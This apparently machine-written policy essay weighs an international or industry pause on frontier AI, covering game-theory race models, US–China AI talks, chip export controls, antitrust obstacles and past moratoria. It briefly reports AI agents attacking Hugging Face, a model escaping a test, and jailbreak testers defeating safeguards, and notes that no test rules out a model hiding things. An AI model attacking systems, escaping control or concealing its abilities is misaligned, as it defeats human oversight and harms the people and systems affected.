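A state that races gains speed but accepts a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. Roussel and colleagues base that figure on surveys of AI researchers. In one of these surveys, which had more than 2,700 respondents, 38% to 51% gave at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes.

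Let *s* be the safety level of a racing state, here 0.85, and let B = (1 − *s*)/σ measure the speed it gains. If P is a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice, it should pause in response to a pausing rival when

C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))(1 − P)/(1 − *s*) − 1,

and should pause even against a racing rival when

C ≥ *s*W(e^B − 1)(1 − P)/(1 − *s*) − 1.

The table applies these formulas to a few cases. Unless stated otherwise, the states are equally capable, W is 1 and σ is 0.1. In the last two rows, the leader's advantage equals the speed a state gains by racing.

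| Case | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| More uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Leader | 0 | 2.6 |
| Follower | 3.2 | 15.1 |

Equal states race when C is below 1.6, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "Preemption". Between 1.6 and 8.9 they play an assurance game, called "Trust", and above 8.9 both pause, which is called "Safe Harmony". If one state is ahead, it has less to gain from racing and pauses more readily, but the follower becomes more reluctant to pause. In the last two rows, when C is between 2.6 and 3.2, the leader pauses while the follower races to overtake it, which they call "Subversion".

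These values of C are not very high. In a winner-takes-all contest, a government with a C of 8.9 would prefer certain defeat to a victory with more than about a 10% chance of ruin. Anyone who thinks that losing control means extinction would probably set C higher. But the formulas also assume that governments believe the risk is 15%. If a government put the risk at 1%, while expecting to gain just as much speed by racing, the first threshold would rise from 1.6 to about 38. The disagreement is therefore probably more about how likely a catastrophe is than how bad it would be, as it was with the harms of delay.

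Roussel and colleagues also use "pause" for something weaker than a moratorium, closer to very careful development than to a halt. In their equations, if both states pause, the contest still ends with one of them winning safely. A state that pauses while an equal rival races still has an 18% chance of winning.

If a state that stopped had no chance of winning, no value of C would make stopping alone worthwhile in the model, because the rival would run the same risk anyway. The result for a joint halt is more robust. If both states stopped completely and valued that outcome half as much as a safe victory, neither would gain by cheating once C exceeded about 2.3.

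The model is also limited to two states, and Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more would leave less room for a moratorium. It doesn't include a third choice, such as continuing with more attention to safety, which is what the companies now propose. Roussel and colleagues expect this middle course to be the best one in some circumstances.

### How much room there is today

Roussel and colleagues conclude that the room for a moratorium "currently appears limited", though they have no measurement of C for any government. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plainer essay based on the paper and published by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, says that current investment and competitive rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect to gain more than they lose by racing.

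They argue that this is changing because governments have begun to take the danger seriously. Their evidence includes President Biden's executive order on AI safety, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the British summit at Bletchley Park, and the safety institutes that followed. These are weak signs of a trend, because President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and a safety institute does not oblige its government to slow down. The Hugging Face attack, which came after the paper, is better evidence of danger because both governments could learn about it without relying on a forecast.

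The essay's stronger argument is that a race for superintelligence differs from the race for the atomic bomb. The bomb's builders understood how it worked and expected it to harm the enemy. A superintelligence that escaped control would threaten its makers as much as their rivals. This gives a government a selfish reason to want limits, but only if it believes in the danger.

### The American lead

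Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, citing a 2026 estimate by Emberson. MIRI estimates six months. A short American pause would use up part of the lead, and a pause of a year or more would probably eliminate it.

A lead measured in months can be misleading, though. If AI is speeding up its own development, as Amodei claims, a seven-month lead now represents more progress than it did two years ago. The leader would then lose more by stopping, and the follower may have more reason to fear a leader that continues.

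The United States also tries to keep its lead by restricting chip sales. The best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence is the H200, which is not the newest. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says these companies have ordered few H200s because they are trying to build their own chips and related technology. He thinks China is "probably many years behind" in both (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). If he is right about the chips and Finke is right about the models, Chinese developers are doing a lot with inferior hardware.

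On 16 November, the administration also acted against Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, although companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Trump has suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced.

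These controls make it safer for the United States to slow down, since China would take longer to catch up, and Amodei relies on them for that reason. But they make an agreement less attractive to China, which would have to stop while behind a rival that was trying to keep it there. In the model, too, a wider gap makes the leader more willing to pause and the follower less willing. The controls also encourage China to produce its own chips, which foreign inspectors would find harder to count than Nvidia's.

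The United States might change this by offering to relax the controls in exchange for inspections, and the MIRI draft would reward members in a similar way. But relaxing the controls would help China catch up if the agreement later collapsed.

### What Washington and Beijing say

President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*. In the model's terms, Trump was claiming that W is close to 1. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements and needed careful management. He also said the United States would not allow "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" it (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026)).

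Trump does not speak for the whole country. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development without waiting for 2027. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model ignores the fact that politicians want to win elections as well as pursue national interests. A different president might therefore want an agreement that Trump refuses, or abandon one a predecessor signed.

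The Chinese press was hostile to Amodei's proposal for a different reason. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party, which called it an attempt to curb China's AI development "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Amodei's plan is easy to read that way, because China would join the talks only after democracies had agreed on the rules. But the newspaper was objecting to American control of the rules, and China might object less to a joint limit it had helped write.

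President Xi Jinping describes AI development as "a symphony of international cooperation" rather than one country's solo performance, according to The Daily Jagran. He promotes open-source AI and has offered to help developing countries build their own capabilities. Xi sounds more open to international rules than Trump does, but none of this is an offer to stop developing AI. Open-source models also spread AI more widely, which would make a moratorium harder to enforce.

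Observers disagree about whether China is racing for superintelligence. The American Enterprise Institute notes that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap towards it with more than $53 billion of investment. A reader of *The Selfish Moratorium* replied that Chinese policy documents are mainly about spreading cheap models through industry and putting AI into robots. If this is right, China has less to gain from winning the race and should find it easier to stop frontier development. But American officials would still have to believe this, and Alibaba's announcement gives them a reason to doubt it.

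### The US-China dialogue

The American and Chinese governments have begun talking about AI risks. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led their first dialogue on AI in September, during trade consultations in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). When Xi visited Washington later that week, the two countries agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Neither promises to limit or slow development.

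The incident channel could still be useful. If AI agents like those that attacked Hugging Face broke into Chinese infrastructure, Washington would need a way to show that it had not ordered the attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would do so now. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the same article, points out that much depends on what counts as an incident and who answers at each end.

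In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster, expected the next round of US-China talks to cover how to classify risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control. It also expected the governments to discuss which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, and how to involve other countries, but it did not mention a slowdown. Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

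Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. China's official news agency, Xinhua, reported more broadly that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

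The governments scheduled the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

None of this amounts to negotiation over a moratorium. In the Straits Times article on the safety talks, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He thought Trump was more willing to talk because he was confident in the American lead, which fits the finding that whoever is ahead can more easily show restraint. But Bessent gives that lead as a reason to keep going, calling it the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

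The dialogue could help a future moratorium mainly by giving both governments the same evidence. If they classified risks in the same way and reported incidents honestly, each would learn what had happened and how dangerous the other thought AI was. In the two-state example, A and B need this information before either can rely on the other to stop. However, the talks are part of the trade consultations, so a dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt them. The current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

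### Stopping alone

The race argument is strongest against one state stopping unconditionally and for a long time. If the United States did this, China would probably take the lead within a year, and the world would still face most of the danger. The United States would also have less influence over the safety of the most advanced systems.

The case for a shorter halt is stronger. If the leading state used three months of a seven-month lead to test its models, it would still be ahead when it resumed. The halt might also reassure its rival. A state that put winning above everything else would be reluctant to stop, so stopping is some evidence that the leader does not. But the rival could also conclude that the leader was in trouble and decide to speed up.

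The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would apply whatever China did. An American government that took the AI race with China seriously could instead make a pause conditional on China adopting a similar one.

### Stopping together

At Davos, Hassabis offered to back a pause if other companies and countries joined. This is the right attitude in an assurance game, where each side wants to stop provided the others do, and it is consistent with refusing to stop alone.

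But a promise of this kind is easy to make. A player in a prisoner's dilemma would also like everyone else to stop, so he might make the same promise and then continue. Hassabis also cannot commit Google's competitors or any government. His promise would be more credible if Google accepted some burden to back it, such as inspections of its data centres before anyone else agreed to them.

States can agree to a moratorium through a treaty that takes effect only when every necessary member has ratified it, so that none has to stop first. But any one of those members can then block the treaty by not ratifying it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, adopted in 1996, requires ratification by 44 named states and has still not entered into force because some of them have not ratified it.

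Lord Hunt points to more successful agreements. One is the nuclear treaty of the 1980s, presumably the one in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. Another is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which 98% of countries have ratified. They show that rivals can make binding agreements on weapons they already have. But the missile treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of breaking it.

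Fear helped make the nuclear agreements possible. Finke notes that President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or higher. Finke thinks such strong beliefs explain why governments accepted inspections they might otherwise have considered too expensive or intrusive. Trump's public remarks suggest nothing like that level of fear about AI, and Xi has endorsed human control without saying how likely he thinks humans are to lose it.

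A state may refuse to join an agreement it can never leave, so many treaties let members withdraw after giving notice. This option is especially important for an AI agreement, because a state's view of AI could change within months. Finke recommends a notice period of four months, about the shortest time in which anyone has yet built a frontier data centre. A member that saw an outsider start building one could then leave in time to respond.

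The notice period would also protect the remaining members. They could prepare to restart development on the same day as the departing member, so that member would gain little by leaving first. A longer period would give the others more warning, but it would also bind every member for longer while an outsider caught up.

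## What a pause would encourage in the AI industry, and how it would end

Companies would respond to a moratorium by changing what they buy, where they work and what they build. In 2023, opponents of the Future of Life Institute's letter predicted that these changes would make a pause counterproductive. They expected research to move abroad or underground, companies to rush into whatever the rule didn't cover, and capabilities to jump suddenly when the pause ended. Another complaint, that a pause would protect the leading firms, has grown louder since the companies began asking for limits.

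### The jump at the end

An overhang is a stock of chips and ideas that accumulates during a pause and becomes usable all at once when the pause ends. In 2023, opponents of a pause pointed mainly to hardware. Chips had been improving fast enough that the same money would buy 16 times as much computing after ten years. Companies now add chips so quickly that a much shorter pause could have a similar effect.

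Suppose a developer's compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's model of breakout time, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, as in MIRI's figures. The developer's effective compute then grows 4 × 3 = 12-fold a year. If it trains a new model every four months, each model normally gets about 2.3 times as much effective compute as the last. The first model after a one-year pause would get 12 times as much as the last one before the pause.

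That model would be no stronger than the one the developer would have had by the same date without a pause. But the pause would do harm because two intermediate models would never have been built, so nobody would have found their faults while they were still small. Someone who fears sudden jumps more than steady progress could therefore oppose a pause on safety grounds.

The twelvefold figure depends on the pause slowing only training. Investors would probably buy fewer chips if developers could not train better models on them, and researchers would learn less without large experiments. If compute only doubled during the year and algorithms became 1.5 times as efficient, the jump would be threefold, not much more than an ordinary step. But customers would still want chips to run existing models, and some engineers say they already have more ideas than computing power to test them. A pause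 would give them time to work through the backlog.

Governments could also lift the limit in stages. In the twelvefold example, if they let training runs grow 3.5-fold every four months, the limit would catch up with the available compute after about two years. Each step would be about one and a half times the usual size, but nobody would jump a whole year's progress at once. Governments would find it hard to keep to the schedule while companies with idle chips pressed for a faster one.

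A six-month pause would lead to a smaller jump, about 3.5-fold, but might achieve very little. *Pause For Thought*, Astral Codex Ten's summary of the 2023 debate, notes that most people expected companies to need more than six months to prepare to train their next big model anyway. Finke sees a related weakness in any fixed end date, because developers who expect a ban to lapse can spend the time getting ready.

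### Moving abroad or underground

If only some countries pause AI development, investors and researchers have more to gain in the countries that don't. In 2023, opponents of a pause thought the least cautious researchers would leave first, or would stay and train models remotely on foreign chips. Companies already rent computing power across borders, which is why the US government extended its chip licences to five more countries in November.

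How quickly the work could move depends partly on how long data centres take to build. According to Finke, the fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre is 12 months, although one company finished a frontier facility in about four. A pause of a few months might end before a newcomer had built a data centre for training models, though it could rent space sooner. A pause of several years would give other countries plenty of time to build their own, unless the makers of advanced chips refused to supply them.

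Secret work would be smaller in scale but probably more dangerous per hour. An illegal laboratory could not invite outside evaluators, and its staff could not report an accident without confessing to a crime. However, this alone is unlikely to make a ban counterproductive. Scher guessed that a research ban would cut frontier work to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If danger is proportional to the amount of work, then even at 10%, an hour of secret work would have to be more than ten times as dangerous as an hour of legal work is now for the ban to increase the total danger.

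The economist Robin Hanson (2026), in *AI Pause Regs Look Risky*, worries more about how far governments would go to prevent such work. He estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year (between threefold and thirtyfold) over the last four years. If it kept falling tenfold a year, an answer that costs $1,000 today would cost $1 in three years. As with falling training costs, a regulator would have to watch more organisations every year to keep the same control. Hanson sees no obvious limit to this expansion, because no clear line divides AI from other software and regulators tend to widen their remit even when technology doesn't change.

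A regulator could instead cover only the strongest systems of the day and stop regulating older ones as the frontier advanced. Hanson thinks this might make sense if stronger systems could keep weaker ones in check. But a moratorium holds the frontier still, so more developers reach it over time and come under the rule. His argument is therefore stronger against a long halt than against pacing. The tenfold trend also comes from years of unrestricted development, and a halt would presumably slow it.

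### Working around the definition

A moratorium has to define what it forbids, which gives developers a reason to work just outside the definition. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a useful precedent because, as Finke points out, it put numerical limits on ships that nobody had yet built. It capped each navy's total battleship tonnage. Navies responded by building large cruisers right up to 10,000 tons, the size above which a ship would have counted towards the cap.

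Something similar happened when the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to fall just below the limits. The United States banned those too a year later, but the Chinese company DeepSeek had H800s by then and used them to train the model that made it famous.

A limit on training compute would push developers towards better algorithms, better data and more post-training. Finke accepts that, for this reason, such a limit would not pause AI development, which makes it closer to pacing than to a moratorium. OpenAI's proposed limit on perplexity has a similar gap, because a company could stop pretraining just short of the limit and spend the rest of its budget on post-training.

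Some of this shift would be welcome, such as if developers turned to specialised medical models or made existing systems cheaper. To prevent the rest, lawmakers could ban dangerous abilities directly, however a developer produced them. Finke mentions systems that can copy themselves without help, carry out cyberattacks alone or do a large share of today's mental work. But nobody has yet defined these abilities well enough to prevent determined evasion, and companies would have a strong incentive to make their models score just below the threshold.

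### Who gains when everybody stops

Whether a pause helps the leading companies depends on what it restricts. A limit at the level of today's best models would let competitors catch up while the leaders waited. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a column on a conservative website, puts the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones, so much of the lead could disappear within a year. A ban on all large training runs, like the one in the MIRI draft, would instead protect the leaders, who could keep selling models that nobody else could legally match.

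The leading companies would also save money. They spend heavily on training new models, partly because a company that stops alone loses customers to the others. If all of them stop, each can keep its customers and cut its spending. This is a reason to be suspicious when competitors ask to slow down together, even if their fears are sincere.

Critics who accuse the companies of regulatory capture can point to older industries. Townhall cites the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which never approved a new trunk airline in 40 years. In AI, these critics worry about the fixed cost of audits. Suppose complying with a licensing law cost $20 million a year. A start-up with sales of $50 million would spend 40% of its revenue on compliance. OpenAI would spend 0.04% of the $50 billion in annualised revenue that it has reportedly described to investors, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3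 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

David Sacks made the best-known version of the charge in a post on 13 September, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces at length. He told Amodei and Altman to go ahead and slow down, arguing that their companies have a duopoly at the frontier and so need nobody's permission. But he said they should stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", or for an approval process that would override product liability. Sacks thinks the companies already have good commercial reasons to be careful, because they could owe enormous damages after a serious cyberattack and customers avoid unpredictable models.

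Sacks is right that a company can slow down without a new law, and Anthropic has since put off training its next model. But his advice works only within the leaders' head start. If competitors are four months behind, two leading companies can slow down by about four months before another company takes the lead. Liability also does little to deter the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it owns and nobody would be alive to sue after an extinction.

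A licensing law need not replace liability. Amodei's first essay did not discuss product liability, as Townhall points out, but in November he said that compliance should not shield a company from claims. The European Union is already tightening its liability rules. From 9 December it will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so victims will not have to prove negligence, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*.

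Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects for a different reason. He thinks Amodei is sincere, but he wants the state to do more and does not want companies to set their own pace. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Without that power, he expects something closer to the auditor Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, so an evaluator earning much less would probably apply for one.

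Amodei's November principles address part of this, because the law would require evaluators and the government could block models. But they do not specify who would employ the evaluators. Sacks and Karpf both doubt the independence of METR, the evaluation group Amodei named as an example. A public inspectorate that hired its own staff and was funded by fees on the companies would meet that objection better than a non-profit with ties to the industry.

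### Anthropic's share listing and the companies' answer

Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its public offering, and its shares began trading on 19 November, 11 days before Amodei's second essay (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Amodei and his six co-founders together hold about 10% of the company, a stake The Paypers values at roughly $150 billion at the offer price. In September, Karpf had remarked that Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public.

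These dates fit more than one explanation. A company preparing to sell shares might talk about danger to look responsible, or to win rules that would keep competitors out. But limits on new models would also limit the growth that investors were paying for. The listing also makes slowing down harder, because Amodei now answers to public shareholders. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists directors' duties among the legal risks of companies slowing down together. A better test of Anthropic's motives is whether it accepts rules that hurt it. The delay to its next model counts in its favour, but Bullock noticed that its lobbyists supported a much weaker bill, which counts against it.

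The companies say they want safety rules rather than protection. Sacks's side has accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license drivers. One reply, in the headline of Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), is that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. The proposed rules would also apply only to frontier companies, so most start-ups would be exempt until they had a frontier model.

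Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need "to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" before starting work, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports. But by October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

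### Why competitors cannot simply agree to stop

The companies want an exemption because the kind of agreement that would make a voluntary pause work could violate competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, an approach called the rule of reason. But they treat a few kinds as illegal per se, without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example. Nicholas Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that a joint pause is, in form, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

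Customers could lose from a pause. Someone who pays monthly for a chatbot gets a better one whenever its maker tries to outdo a competitor. If the makers agree to hold back, she pays the same and waits longer for improvements.

Safety may not be a good enough defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might treat an AI pause more leniently, because a catastrophe would largely harm people who had bought nothing from the companies, but the companies could not count on that.

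The legal risk depends on how the companies organise the pause. Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and others stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If each signs its own contract with a shared auditor, the risk is higher, because one company's failed test still reduces the others' output. A formal pact carries the most risk. Its commitments, notifications, inspections and penalties would make it more credible, but they would also be evidence of an agreement.

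A test case began on 18 September, when four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. As Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the subscribers claim that the companies reached an illegal deal largely on 12 September, when the others' leaders publicly endorsed Amodei's essay. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself. The claim looks hard to prove, because American courts usually require more evidence of an agreement than similar statements or behaviour. But even a weak case can be expensive to fight, and a successful plaintiff can collect three times the damage suffered.

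Competition lawyers disagree about the companies' chances under antitrust law. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* quotes David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output in the long run. He would rely on the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which permits a restriction that a legitimate joint project needs. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies have weakened their position with their own statements, when they could have presented shared safety protocols as the aim and slower releases as a consequence.

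Clubic also notes that the European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars after they worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The case is more a warning against shared safety standards that members promise not to exceed than against slowing down.

American officials have offered little help. Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. In the post that Townhall reproduces, Sacks advised Amodei and Altman simply to make a pact against building superintelligence. Taken literally, such a pact could violate antitrust law.

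Congress could pass a narrow antitrust exemption, since existing law only partly protects joint research, according to Holland & Knight. The agencies could also publish guidance, though the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) presents differing views on whether that is necessary. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a statute requiring every developer to stop at a stated threshold, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy. Competition law is therefore an obstacle to a pause organised by companies, but not to one imposed by Congress.

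### How a pause could last too long or end too soon

In March 2011, after the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, the German government ordered the country's oldest reactors to shut for three months. They never restarted, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. Opponents of an AI pause used this example in 2023 to argue that a temporary ban tends to become permanent. One of them estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date. The German case doesn't clearly support their argument, because the country had planned since 2002 to give up nuclear power and had only postponed the date in 2010.

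An AI pause could still drift in the same way. If it can end only once developers prove their systems are safe, it may never end, since no existing test can rule out that a model is hiding something. People who want to protect their jobs would have reason to defend the ban even if safety research succeeded. The overhang would also grow, so lifting the ban would look more frightening each year.

Hanson finds the word "pause" misleading because he sees little sign that reliable methods of controlling AI are close, so rules that last as long as regulators are worried could last a very long time. A reader commented on his article that extra time would help even without new discoveries, because haste makes companies careless with the safety methods they already have. If the reader is right, some of the benefit would come early, and a pause would not need to last until a breakthrough.

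An agreement between rival states could just as easily end too soon. A new government might withdraw, an outsider might catch up, or breakout time might become too short for inspectors to detect a violation in time. A commenter on the 2023 essay *AI pause will likely backfire* objected that some supporters see a pause only as a stopgap while governments arrange stronger international regulation. Even then, the pause would have to last until the regulation is ready.

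The rule for what happens when governments disagree can matter as much to a pause's survival as the governments' opinions. Suppose that two governments review a pause once a year, and that each has a 90% chance of wanting to continue. If continuing requires both to agree, the pause has an 81% chance of surviving each review and a 35% chance of surviving five. If ending it requires both to agree, it has a 95% chance of surviving five. Real governments do not make a fresh decision each year, so the true difference might be smaller.

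### Conditions for ending a pause

Finke examines the terms for ending eight earlier agreements or sets of agreements on arms, climate and the ozone layer. None specifies an achievement that would end the whole treaty. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied member can leave. For an AI agreement, he distinguishes conditions that would end it from those that would only relax it, for instance by raising the limit on training compute in steps.

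He rates seven options by how well they track the real danger, how easily the parties could verify them, how much freedom they leave each state, and how good their precedents are.

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Tracks the danger | Easy to verify | Leaves states free | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
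| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A condition for the parties to choose later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Only progress in safety and preparedness tracks the danger well, but Finke has no ready-made way to measure it. A council of experts could judge it, though a government might disagree with the council about which risks matter or how much risk to accept. A concrete test would be easier to verify but might mislead, ending the pause too soon. Finke cites an experiment by Zou and colleagues, who paid people to make an AI system produce harmful answers. In 3,000 hours, no tester succeeded on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public,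 several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

The other options also have problems. If the ban ended after a period without AI incidents, somebody who wanted to prolong it could cause incidents on purpose, and a quiet period under the ban would not show that stronger systems were safe. If the parties had to build a global AI project before lifting the limit, any state whose participation was essential could keep the limit in place by refusing to join.

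Finke therefore recommends a compromise in which the parties would limit training for five years and meanwhile set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the limit. Those conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties could not agree on them in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. This protects states from an unintended permanent ban. But since an extension needs agreement, a government that wanted to resume could block the conditions and wait. In Gan's main example of an agreement, monitoring would also become too expensive long before five years had passed.

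### Three earlier moratoria

Scientists and governments have stopped dangerous research before. The closest precedents are the moratoriums on recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms; gain-of-function research, which gives viruses new abilities such as spreading more easily; and nuclear weapons tests.

| | Recombinant DNA | Gain-of-function research | Nuclear testing |
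|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Biologists' fears, before any accident | Accidents in US government laboratories and a dispute over altered flu viruses | Public fear of fallout and the start of test-ban talks |
| Scope | Certain experiments, by voluntary agreement | New US government funding for work on flu, SARS and MERS viruses | All test explosions by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union |
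| Length | Seven months for most experiments; federal guidelines after 23 months | Three years and two months | Almost three years |
| Ending | Safety guidelines | Special review before funding | The Soviet Union resumed testing |

In July 1974, a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off certain recombinant DNA experiments, such as adding antibiotic resistance to bacteria that did not naturally have it. In February 1975, scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to each experiment's estimated risk. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued formal guidelines in June 1976 and later relaxed them as the dangers came to seem smaller.

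This shows that researchers can stop before an accident and later restart. The biologists could restart because they agreed on physical precautions, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that would die outside them. AI developers have no equivalent that they trust, as the July escape from a test showed. The biologists also had little revenue to lose. Genentech, the company that did most to turn the technique into an industry, began in April 1976, after most of the experiments had resumed. The biologists largely wrote their own rules, so Karpf's complaint about AI companies would have applied to them too.

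The gain-of-function pause began in October 2014, after a series of accidents involving anthrax, smallpox and bird flu at government laboratories. It stopped 21 projects, but the NIH later made exceptions for ten of them. It had no fixed end date and lasted until December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for the riskiest proposals. The review did not settle the matter, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt to funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

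The government could impose this pause quickly because it was paying for the research. It doesn't have that leverage over frontier AI companies, one of which has just raised $81.3 billion from investors. The pause also did not apply to privately funded or foreign laboratories, so it isn't evidence that a funding ban can stop a whole field. It does show that a pause can lead to a licensing system instead of a permanent ban, but that took more than three years even though at most a few dozen grants were involved.

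The nuclear testing moratorium is the best precedent for a pause between rival states. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had stopped testing by early November 1958, while they negotiated a treaty. They had no agreed inspections, and at the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing as long as it gave notice. France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961 with almost no warning, and the United States followed two weeks later.

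The nuclear testing moratorium had the side effects that opponents of an AI pause predict. It banned test explosions but not weapons production, and the American stockpile roughly tripled between 1958 and 1961. When the Soviet Union resumed testing, it carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. Its scientists had clearly kept preparing during the moratorium. An AI company that expected a pause to end could also keep preparing during it.

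The nuclear case is less useful for judging the effects of commercial pressure. Governments funded the weapons laboratories, which lost no customers when testing stopped, whereas an AI company that stopped improving its products would disappoint its customers and shareholders. Nuclear tests are also far easier to detect than training runs. In 1963, the three governments banned tests in the air, in space and under water, where each could detect the others' tests from a distance. They continued to test underground, where an explosion was harder to tell from an earthquake.

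## Whether declining to act is a policy choice

Some opponents of a moratorium accuse its supporters of refusing to engage with AI, as critics say many governments did with climate change. They add that refusing to engage is itself a policy choice. A government is usually partly responsible for what it lets happen. But that doesn't mean a moratorium is the same as doing nothing, since enforcing one would take a great deal of work.

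### Four meanings of "refusing to engage"

The phrase can mean any of four things:

- not building AI, as when a company trains no frontier models or a state allows none on its territory
- not using it, as when a hospital, a ministry or a person does without AI tools
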